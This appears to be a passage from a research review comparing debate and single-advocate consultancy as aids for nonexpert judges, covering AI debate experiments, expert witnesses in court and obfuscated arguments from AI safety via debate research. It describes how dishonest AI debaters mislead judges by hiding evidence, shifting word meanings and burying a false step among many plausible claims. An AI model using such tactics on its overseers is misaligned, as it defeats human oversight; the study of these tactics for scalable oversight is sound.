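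With stronger AI advocates, people were again more accurate after debates than after consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the researchers used the one that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. All debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a different, smaller set of questions.

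| Advocates | Debate accuracy | s − f | Consultancy accuracy | s − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 0.68 | 74% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 0.56 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.56 |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, some judges could question the debaters between rounds, while others read a finished transcript. Both groups were equally accurate. This is surprising, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. It also makes it doubtful that the judges succeeded because of skilful questioning.

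Judges tended to be right more often when they were more confident. In debates without questions, Khan and colleagues could discard every judgment below 75% confidence and still keep 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Pooling several people's judgments of the same question raised accuracy after debates to between 95% and 98%. Confidence was a less reliable guide in the experiment with human debaters, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

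Neither group of judges was a random sample of nonexperts. Khan and colleagues began with 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well. Skill also varied widely among the judges in the earlier experiment. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. A journal might do better than these averages if it picked editors by their record on cases with known answers, and worse if it picked them for other reasons.

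### Why the judges erred

Both groups of researchers read the sessions in which judges had chosen the wrong answer and noted the causes. The table shows the percentage of mistakes to which each cause contributed. One mistake could have several causes. A dash means the cause could not occur or the researchers did not list it.

| Cause | Michael: consultancies | Michael: debates | Khan: consultancies | Khan: debates |
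|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Honest advocate used the evidence poorly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 24 | 29 | 3 | 5 |
| Honest advocate did not answer the opponent | 0 | 21 | – | 26 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8 | 25 | – | – |
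| Judge misread the question | 4 | 17 | – | – |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | – | – | 14 | – |
| Quotations could hardly show the correct answer | – | – | 5 | 26 |
| The answer required large inferences beyond the text | 8 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The percentages in the first two columns come from only 25 consultancies and 24 debates, so one session changes them by about four points. Khan and colleagues examined 161 mistakes. In both cases the researchers knew the right answer when they decided what had gone wrong, so an overlooked argument may have seemed clearer to them than it did to the judge.

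A consultant could quote passages that supported the wrong answer and leave out the ones that refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if the consultant gave none, that could mean either that there was none or that the consultant was hiding it. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with better-informed and more skilful consultants.

Judges made fewer mistakes in debates than in consultancies, so the larger share of debate mistakes that the table attributes to inattention does not mean that debate made judges careless. Human judges overlooked a clear argument in about 6% of all debates between people and 5% of all consultancies. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the figures were about 3% and 2%. Hidden evidence contributed to mistakes in about 14% of all consultancies in the first study and 16% in the second. Debate seems to have helped mainly because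 an opponent could present evidence that a consultant would have left out.

That only works if the opponent is competent. When judges chose wrongly after a debate, the honest debater had often failed to use the best passage or answer the other side. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because better debaters should make fewer such mistakes. They acknowledge, however, that dishonest debaters would also improve and might find strategies that nobody in the experiment thought of.

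Khan and colleagues have some evidence on which side gains more from greater skill. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct decisions, because persuasiveness helped the correct side more than the wrong one. More persuasive consultants led to fewer. Tests with human judges and two weaker models agreed with the first finding, as the judges were less accurate after debates between those models. All of these models had gone through training that tends to make them honest, so the results may not hold for a system that is good at deceiving people. (Advocates can also win by means that have little to do with evidence, which is a subject of its own.)

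Human judges also usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. This mostly helped, but in two of the 24 debates they judged wrongly, the debater with the correct answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. An author whose work is sound could lose a dispute in the same way, through one careless sentence in the reply.

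### Judges who hold opinions or lack the skill

In all of these experiments, the judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the story. The heatwave editor has the whole manuscript but still can't judge the dispute, because the manuscript doesn't explain what a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes. Researchers at New York University piloted a setup closer to the editor's situation, in which people who could not program judged disputes about code, but dropped it.

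Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had views on the subject. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people who shared the scientific mainstream's views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A correct general belief is of limited use in judging such a claim, because someone convinced that masks work may be too quick to reject it.

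Each judge first marked the claim true or false. Then either two copies of GPT-4o debated it for three rounds, or a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time. The advocates had relevant sources and cited them. There were 448 sessions with a debate and 448 with a single advocate.

Judges answered correctly 63.2% of the time before debates and 70.1% afterward, a gain of about seven percentage points. Consultancies did not improve their accuracy, which fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0%.

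Rahman and colleagues also report how the outcome depended on whether the consultant was right, which makes it possible to calculate s and f.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct consultant (s) | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Believed a wrong consultant (f) | 71% | 53% | 63% |
| s − f | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

These judges believed nearly three quarters of all consultants. Among judges who had started with the correct answer, 60% of the mainstream ones and 39% of the sceptical ones switched when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. Their main weakness was that they believed a single advocate too readily. They could not do this in a debate, because believing one side meant rejecting the other.

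The mainstream judges appeared to benefit more from debate than the sceptical judges. They were right 71% of the time after debates and 56% after consultancies, while the sceptical judges were right 69% and 64% of the time. The sceptical judges' 5-point gain could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups' gains could be too (p = 0.13 in a model that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person). It is safer to conclude that judges were more accurate overall after debates than after consultancies, and that both groups were about equally accurate after debates.

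Judges were too confident after both debates and consultancies, especially when they were more than 80% sure. One way to measure this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% gives 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always reporting 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

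The published version by Rahman and colleagues adds claims about climate change. Debate improved accuracy more than consultancy did on both subjects, by 4 to 10 points. The advantage was about 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably smaller on climate claims, and its size may depend heavily on the subject.

An editor who distrusts both sides can also look the matter up, but this can backfire. In a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Recchia and colleagues report that their participants became more confident in wrong answers after doing research online. They also reanalysed older data and concluded that some earlier positive results with human evaluators deserve less confidence than they had received. In the heatwave dispute, an editor who searches for the name of the test will soon find it described as "distribution-free", as the authors claimed, and may mistake this for confirmation.

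### When both advocates may be wrong

The judges in the studies above all knew that one of two answers was correct. Elasky and Nakasako removed this guarantee by letting AI debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems, so that both could be wrong. Weaker AI systems were the judges. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw the debaters' answers without the arguments did as well as or better than judges under either procedure.

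Elasky and Nakasako trace the problem mainly to cases in which both debaters were wrong. The judges tended to endorse plausible-sounding arguments, and reading the debate strengthened this tendency. More encouragingly, debate improved more than consultancy on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, when the researchers generated four versions of each speech and used the best. They suggest that training the debaters might change the results, but call this speculative.

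The findings suggest that a critic should help when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Both conditions matter. Suppose, for example, that half of the answers are wrong and that a judge working alone classifies 70% of all answers correctly. A critic objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones. If the judge upholds every objection and accepts every other answer, accuracy falls to 60%, because the judge has adopted the opinions of a less accurate critic.

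With a better critic, who objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, the same trusting judge reaches 80% accuracy. Suppose the judge instead checks the objections, and upholds 90% of those to wrong answers and 20% of those to correct ones. The judge then rejects 72% of the wrong answers and only 4% of the correct ones, which raises accuracy to 84%.

When a critic objects to everything, an objection is no evidence of an error. A judge who upholds every objection would then reject every answer and be right half of the time, no matter how much the critic knows. Similarly, the researchers in the debate and consultancy experiments assigned each advocate a side, so an advocate's support for an answer was no evidence that it was correct. Only the content of the argument could help the judge, and only to the extent that the judge could assess it.

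Nobody has tested this condition on people. The experiments behind it used only AI judges, and human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure Khan and colleagues tried. A test would not be hard to design. Researchers could vary how well critics classify answers and whether judges have the means to check them, then compare the judges' decisions with those they make alone.

### Disputes in which the judge can see the work

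Debate probably has less of an advantage over consultancy when the judge has access to the disputed work. Consultants who deceived people most often did so by hiding evidence, and an editor can look for that evidence in the manuscript. For example, if a critic quotes only half a sentence from the methods section, the editor may read the rest.

How much the advantage shrinks depends on what the editor is likely to read. In the human debates about short stories, judges saw 3.5% of the text on average and still found the correct answer most of the time. Editors may have access to supplementary files, code and long proofs but read as little of them as the judges saw of the stories. In those cases the results should carry over fairly well. When the reviewer of the wireless sensor patch pointed to a half-second pause in the code, it served the same purpose as a debater's verified quotation. Anyone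 could check it, and the authors could have pointed to another line if the reviewer had misunderstood the program.

The results carry over less well to disputes about what the evidence means. In the heatwave dispute, both sides can quote a true sentence, one saying that the test is distribution-free and the other that it requires independent observations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. That was a sensible way to decide questions about a story, but judges could not have used it to decide which of these two sentences settles the matter. Khan and colleagues limit their results to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Even with questions about stories, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation in about a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong.

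For such disputes, the 70% accuracy on COVID-19 claims may be a better guide than the 84% and 88% on stories, because the people judging the COVID-19 claims also had to weigh cited evidence that they could not fully assess. But they were members of the public with strong opinions on a political subject. An editor judging a statistical objection may have more relevant training and less at stake, so 70% is not a sound estimate of editors' accuracy.

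Real advocates also differ from the experimental ones in ways that could raise or lower accuracy. Critics and authors usually believe what they argue, and people who know a subject are presumably right more often than chance. An editor can therefore learn something from the fact that a well-informed critic objects at all, which a judge in a debate experiment could not. But nobody ensures that the two sides are equally skilled. Like the honest debaters who picked the wrong quotation, a correct critic may explain the objection badly, and the authors may know the paper far better than the critic does.

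A real objection may be only half right, so an editor who assumes that either the critic or the author must be right may pick the more plausible of two wrong accounts. The results with AI judges make this a reasonable worry, but they don't measure how often people make this mistake.

If only 5% of objections were valid, even an editor who matched the judges in the human debates (s = 0.84, f = 0.16) would be a poor filter, because only about 22% of the objections they upheld would be valid. The experiments always gave the judge an even chance of hearing a correct advocate, so they don't show whether people keep the same s and f when most objections are bad.

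A quarter of the debates between people that judges got wrong had ended after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. An editor could do something similar by sending a tentative ruling, with reasons, to both the critic and the authors before making it final.

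The editor could also ask them for evidence that does not need to be taken on trust. In the heatwave dispute, either side could simulate heatwaves for two periods that do not differ, give neighbouring regions the same weather, and run the test many times. A valid test would show a difference about 5% of the time. This one, with nine identical regional figures for each heatwave, would show a difference almost every time, so the editor could see that something was wrong without understanding the formula.

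## Judges and jurors faced with opposing expert witnesses

In legal disputes, each side often hires an expert witness, the two experts contradict each other, and people without scientific training decide whom to believe. Judge Learned Hand observed in 1901 that jurors need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, but that this also makes it hard for them to tell a good expert from a bad one (recounted in Imwinkelried, 2020).

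### What the Daubert standard asks of a judge

In the United States, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert at all. From the 1920s, many judges admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method behind the evidence themselves. It suggested several questions:

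- Could a test show that the theory is false? (A theory for which this is possible is called falsifiable.)
- Have other scientists reviewed the research, and has a journal published it?
- How often does the technique give wrong results, and do any standards govern its use?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

No single answer settles the matter. The Court also told judges to consider only the expert's method, not the conclusion, in a passage that the Manhattan Institute quotes. A judge may therefore exclude an expert who reached a correct conclusion by a bad method.

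The justices expected some bad science to reach jurors, but they thought that cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof would keep it from misleading them. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent most of three decades testing these assumptions and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

### Whether judges and lawyers notice flaws

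Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a stratified random sample of 400 state court judges, designed to represent state judges in general. Only 5% of the judges showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates, according to a summary in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010). Few asked the interviewer to explain the terms. The survey tested vocabulary as much as judgment, though, and a judge who can't explain falsifiability may still see that a particular study proves nothing.

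Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this more directly. Judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a social psychologist wanted to testify about her own research. She had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a planted flaw:

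| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it |
|---|---|
| Sound | 17% |
| No control group, so nothing to compare the men's behaviour with | 11% |
| Confound, meaning that the groups also differed in some other way | 17% |
| Possible experimenter bias, because the staff's expectations could affect the results | 24% |

Accepting an expert's evidence can count as upholding an objection, just as believing a consultant did in the previous section. Here s is the share of sound expert evidence that a court accepts, and f is the share of flawed evidence. "Sound" describes only the study, since an expert with a flawed study may still reach a true conclusion. For these judges s was 0.17 and f averaged about 0.17 over the three flawed versions, so their discrimination was about zero.

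The judges may have been better at recognizing flawed studies than this result suggests. With an s of 0.17, discrimination could not have exceeded 0.17 even if they had rejected every flawed study. They may also have had legal reasons for excluding the evidence, such as doubts about its relevance. However, Kovera describes a later experiment, from 2019, in which judges were likely to admit an expert's intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable, which a general reluctance to admit evidence can't explain.

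The judges' ratings of the harassment research were more encouraging. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did and the confounded study lower, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more or less lenient. But the researchers did not assign the training at random, and judges who sought it out may already have been better at such questions. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which judges are supposed to consider under Daubert, had no effect on their decisions.

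Lawyers are supposed to point out what a judge misses. In a study published in 2002, Kovera and two colleagues gave lawyers the same materials, and 95% of the lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, whatever the quality of her research. Lawyers have a duty to their clients, so this doesn't show that they failed to notice the flaws. But their plans for cross-examination rarely mentioned problems with the study's design, and they questioned the sound study as often as the flawed ones. A judge could therefore learn almost nothing about the quality of the research from such a lawyer's objection.

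### What jurors notice without help

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave 248 people eligible for jury service a similar case, with different versions of the research. In the sound version, men were randomly assigned to see sexualised or neutral advertisements and then met a female interviewer who did not know which they had seen. In the confounded version, one woman interviewed all the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference between the groups might have come from the interviewers rather than the advertisements. In the biased version, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen.

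The participants rated the sound study higher than the one without a control group, but not higher than the confounded study or the biased one. None of the flaws affected their verdicts. *I Spy with My Little Eye* reports the same pattern in the quality ratings of 223 Californians, who read a 16-page summary of a child abuse trial in which the expert testified for the defence about children's memories of a medical examination.

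A missing control group may be easier to notice because jurors can see that there is no comparison. The heatwave study has a comparison, but its test relies on a faulty assumption about the data. Jurors would probably find that flaw at least as hard to notice as a confound.

All of these experiments required people to find a flaw by themselves. The results show why courts need opposing experts, but the experiments did not test how well jurors would do once an opposing expert had explained the flaw.

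### Better discrimination or more doubt

An opposing expert can help jurors recognise flawed evidence, which psychologists call sensitivity, or just make them doubt all experts, which they call scepticism. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* attributes the distinction to Cutler and colleagues, who applied it to experts on eyewitness memory.

Suppose that in each of 200 trials, an expert testifies that a company's safety test was faulty. The expert's analysis is sound in 100 trials and flawed in the other 100. The table compares what jurors might do with no opposing expert, with one who produces scepticism, and with one who produces sensitivity.

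| | No opposing expert | Scepticism | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound analyses believed | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Flawed analyses believed | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| s | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| f | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| s − f | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Correct rulings out of 200 | 130 | 130 | 150 |

Scepticism lowers both s and f by 0.2. The jurors believe 20 fewer flawed analyses but also 20 fewer sound ones, so their discrimination stays at 0.3 and they make as many mistakes as before. Companies win more often, whether their safety tests are faulty or good.

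The second row is the same under scepticism and sensitivity, so an experiment that uses only flawed testimony can't distinguish them. In one such experiment, 155 mock jurors heard invalid evidence about a hair comparison in a sexual assault trial. An opposing expert led to more not guilty verdicts, but instructions from the judge made no difference. The expert may have taught the jurors what was wrong with the evidence, but might also have turned them against a sound hair comparison.

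Scepticism would prevent more mistakes than it caused if most of the analyses were flawed. Whether jurors should trust experts less therefore depends on how much flawed expert evidence reaches them, which mock trials cannot show.

### What a second expert does to jurors

Levett and Kovera tested the effect of an opposing expert in 2008. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called either no expert, an expert who did not discuss the defence expert's methods, or one who did.

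In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, jurors who read testimony from a prosecution expert convicted more often, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound and whether or not the prosecution expert had discussed its methods. These jurors had become more doubtful of both experts. They rated the sound research higher than research without a control group only if the prosecution expert had discussed its methods, and even that difference was just marginally significant.

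Kovera proposes that the second expert made jurors question whether scientists generally accepted the research. A party with enough money can usually find an expert who will disagree even when most scientists don't, so the presence of an opposing expert is weak evidence that scientists are divided.

Doubting both experts can favour one side. In this trial it helped the prosecution, presumably because the defence had relied on its expert to raise doubts. Similarly, a journal editor who distrusts both a critic and an author will probably leave the paper as it is, which favours the author.

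*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three further experiments, based on a sexual harassment trial, research on children's suggestibility and a murder trial. Conventional opposing experts again made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony. Levett also tried several ways to improve the procedure, but the results were inconclusive.

Research on eyewitnesses has produced similar results. Experts in these trials explain why witnesses make mistakes, for instance because the light was poor. Ideally, this would make jurors trust witnesses less only when the conditions were bad. In a review of 12 studies from before 1995, Leippe and Eisenstadt found that experts made jurors more sceptical of witnesses in 10. Eight of the studies could test whether experts helped jurors distinguish good conditions from bad, and only two of those found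 that they did.

Judges' instructions can also make jurors more skeptical of evidence without making them better at judging its strength. New Jersey introduced jury instructions that explain the weaknesses of eyewitness memory and police line-ups. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The odds of a conviction were about 2.5 times as high with the standard instruction as with the new one, but the new instruction did not make jurors better at distinguishing the strong identification from the weak one.

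### What has helped jurors tell experts apart

An opposing expert can do better by showing jurors the problem. Kovera reports an exception to the usual scepticism in a 2015 experiment with Jones, in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and explain why they undermined its conclusions. In the heatwave dispute, the critic could show the editor a chart of the nine regional figures rising and falling together.

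Scientifically informed cross-examination of an expert made jurors better at recognising a missing control group, which they could sometimes notice on their own. It did not make them better at recognising a test that was unreliable or failed to measure what it was supposed to, so its value is limited for more technical objections.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested cross-examination when both sides had an expert. In groups of six, 192 students listened to recorded testimony from a case in which a worker blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. One expert described a sound experiment on rats, and the other described a poor one without a control group. The researchers varied which side had the better study and gave the experts similar credentials and fees.

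All the students heard lawyers attack both experts over their qualifications, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after discussing the case.

| | Strong expert | Weak expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks only, before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
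| Personal attacks only, after discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| Flaws in the study also mentioned, before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Flaws in the study also mentioned, after discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

Students who had heard about the flaws ended up trusting the weak expert less and the strong expert more. This fits sensitivity rather than scepticism, which would have lowered both ratings. Most of the change came after group discussion, so the discussion was partly responsible. The effect on verdicts was smaller. On a 22-point scale combining verdict and confidence, students who had heard about the flaws averaged about one point higher than the others, both before and after discussion.

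However, nobody in the experiment attacked the strong study's methods. The students heard only valid objections to a study's design, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected invalid ones. A confident lawyer might have lowered the strong expert's rating just as much with an unfounded complaint about the rats. The survey of lawyers suggests that such complaints would be common.

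Scurich and Thompson (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, came closer to testing both kinds of objection. They gave jurors at a county courthouse a hypothetical case in which an expert matched a bite mark to the defendant and a lawyer suggested that irrelevant information about the case had influenced the expert's judgment. This objection is much stronger if the expert had seen such information. According to Knowt's *Study Notes*, a student summary, jurors trusted the expert less and convicted less often if the expert admitted having seen it, while the objection had little effect if the expert had been kept from it. Jurors can apparently judge an objection well when its validity depends on a simple fact that the expert has to state in court.

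Statistical objections rarely depend on a fact that simple, which is a reason to train judges and jurors. *I Spy with My Little Eye* cites research in which students' statistical and methodological reasoning did not improve during law school, so the training would have to come from elsewhere. The results for trained judges in the harassment study give some reason to think it would help.

US federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert. Jurors then don't have to choose between two hired experts, and they have less reason to suspect that one side bought the opinion. But jurors who simply follow the neutral expert will also make that expert's mistakes. The ratings collected by Kim and colleagues were compatible with experts who accept 95% of valid criticisms but also 44% of invalid ones.

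### How well mock trials represent real ones

Mock jurors spend an hour or two on a case, often read a summary instead of watching witnesses, and know that their verdict has no real consequences. In many experiments, they also decide alone. Real jurors have more time and a stronger reason to pay attention.

Some evidence suggests that effort helps people judge expert testimony. *I Spy with My Little Eye* describes a harassment experiment in which people who enjoy demanding mental work responded to a missing control group in both their ratings and their verdicts. If so, real jurors may do better than mock ones because they may try harder. But effort can't replace knowledge a juror never acquired, and the judges who missed planted flaws were professionals, though they too were ruling on an imaginary case.

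People may also recognise good research without letting it affect their decision. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people with and without doctorates short legal cases and summaries of research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Both groups considered studies with about 1,000 participants more reliable than studies with about 10. Those with doctorates also preferred replications and meta-analyses to single studies. Yet none of these differences changed either group's judgments of guilt. Wiechert and colleagues caution that the cases were short and written, with no deliberation or opposing arguments, so the results do not show how juries behave.

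Even the result on sample size may depend on how researchers present the information. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises earlier work in which people without instruction did not realise that small samples are more likely to mislead. In the newer experiment, each participant saw both large and small studies, which makes the contrast easy to notice, but a juror who hears about only one study has nothing to compare it with.

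Another reason for caution is that Kovera took part in many of these experiments, and several used versions of the same harassment case. Eyewitness studies by other researchers support the finding that warnings often produce general scepticism, but they concern trust in witnesses more than trust in scientific methods.

Studies of real courts avoid the artificial setting of experiments but have no independent standard for checking whether the judges were right. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* reports that, in the opinions Dixon and Gill examined, the chance that reliability would be disputed was 68% to 71% in the four years before Daubert and 76% to 89% in the four years after. Judges also found experts unreliable more often after the ruling. Raloff reports in *Science News* that challenges to experts in federal civil cases rose from about 20 a year in the early 1980s to nearly 150 a year in the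 late 1990s, while the number of cases grew by only 30%.

*Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Miletich and colleagues, 2002) describes the Federal Judicial Center's surveys of federal judges in 1991 and 1998. In 1991, 75% of the judges said they had admitted all the expert evidence offered to them. Judges were less likely to admit such evidence in the 1998 survey, so they had evidently become stricter. Researchers cannot tell whether the judges had also become better at recognising unsound methods, because they do not know which of the excluded experts had used sound ones.

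Evidence from real jurors is harder to obtain. Horan and Goodman-Delahunty (2020) interviewed some of the jurors and other people involved in an Australian child sexual assault trial about its expert evidence. Such interviews can show what jurors found confusing or convincing, but they can't give a value for s or f.

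## Why a wrong argument can win

The case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The assumption rests on four premises:

1. A false conclusion depends on at least one false step.
2. The opponent can find that step.
3. The opponent can explain the fault in terms the judge can check.
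4. The judge recognises the fault and rules accordingly.

A wrong argument can win if any one of these four conditions fails. If each held in 90% of disputes, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66%.

One of their examples shows how little a judge has to check when all four hold. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

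### When every step looks right

In the prime example, a wrong total guarantees a wrong part. Irving and colleagues describe a case without that guarantee. Suppose the debaters disagree about how a random process, such as the weather, usually develops, and Alice presents a simulated run in which she picked the random outcome that suited her at each step. If each outcome had a one-in-three chance, no single step will look suspicious, but the chance of 20 such outcomes in a row is about one in 3.5 billion. Bob can't point to a false step because there isn't one. He may be able to present another plausible run that ends differently, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair simulation.

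Researchers can mislead in a similar way when they analyse data. In the heatwave study, they would have to decide how hot a heatwave must be, which regions to include and how long after the heat a death counts. If they always chose the option that favoured their hypothesis, a critic might find each choice defensible even though the result was wrong. The critic would then have to object to the whole pattern of choices, for instance by showing that other reasonable choices give a different result.

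The false step may also go unstated. The heatwave authors were right that their test is "distribution-free" but wrong about what follows from that. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe this problem in their tests of debate with human debaters and judges, where a dishonest debater could build a misleading argument entirely from true statements. They responded with a rule that lets the opponent challenge whether the statements support the answer.

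Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later claimed whichever meaning was convenient. The heatwave authors, for example, might let the editor believe that "distribution-free" means free of all assumptions, then say when challenged that they meant only assumptions about the shape of the curve. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy can't adapt its answer because it has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. An editor could get some of the same benefit by asking authors to define an important term before showing them the objection.

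Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Such conclusions are awkward for debate because Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if the opponent exposes a flaw in any one point. This rule keeps debates short, but it would be unfair to a debater who had admitted that each point was weak. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in every point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

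### When nobody can find the flaw

To challenge Alice's count of the primes, Bob must know which half she got wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The original theory didn't account for this work. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, it assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponential number of computing steps.

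A dishonest debater can use what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so it must contain a mistake, but neither knows where. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

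Their example from formal logic shows how to hide a mistake among as many plausible steps as one likes. Suppose a debater must defend a false statement F. The debater picks three unrelated statements A, B and C, each of which both sides consider 50% likely to be true, and makes four claims:

1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

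The logic is sound. Claims 1 and 2 together imply A, claims 3 and 4 imply "if A, then F", and from these two results F follows. Since F is false, at least one claim must be false. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is possible to work out which:

| A | The other statement | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1 |
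| False | B is false | 2 |
| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |

In every case, exactly one of the four claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being false. The debater can defend each claim with two more in the same way, which doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. Ten doublings from the original statement produce 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true, even though the conclusion is certainly false.

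A judge with time to check 20 of these claims has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. If the judge upholds an objection only after finding a false claim, s is about 0.02 and f is 0, so discrimination is close to zero. If the judge instead accepts the critic's word that there must be a mistake somewhere, discrimination is zero, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument of 1,024 steps, making s and f both 1.

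Nobody would argue with a journal editor in this form, and Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would be a serious problem in practice. An honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than checking a proof of the quick test, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means more than failing to find the factors. They worry more about ordinary arguments, where a dishonest debater can choose supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and similar to what an honest debater would say. After doing this enough times, the debater has probably got the judge to assume several useful falsehoods.

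As far as the researchers could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. One already had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement about any of that argument's final claims was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

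This is evidence that people can construct such arguments, but it doesn't show how often the arguments would succeed. Michael and colleagues describe the physics debates as small-scale experiments on tricky questions, meant to explore the limits of debate. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden mistakes.

Critics can avoid the problem of obfuscation by naming a specific faulty step. Obfuscation hurts critics who know that a conclusion is false, perhaps because it contradicts an established result, but can't say where the proof goes wrong. They can present the contradiction to the editor instead. The author may answer that the critic's own argument must contain a mistake, and the editor then has to compare the two arguments. This is easier if one of them is short enough to check completely.

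### Estimating the risk instead of finding the error

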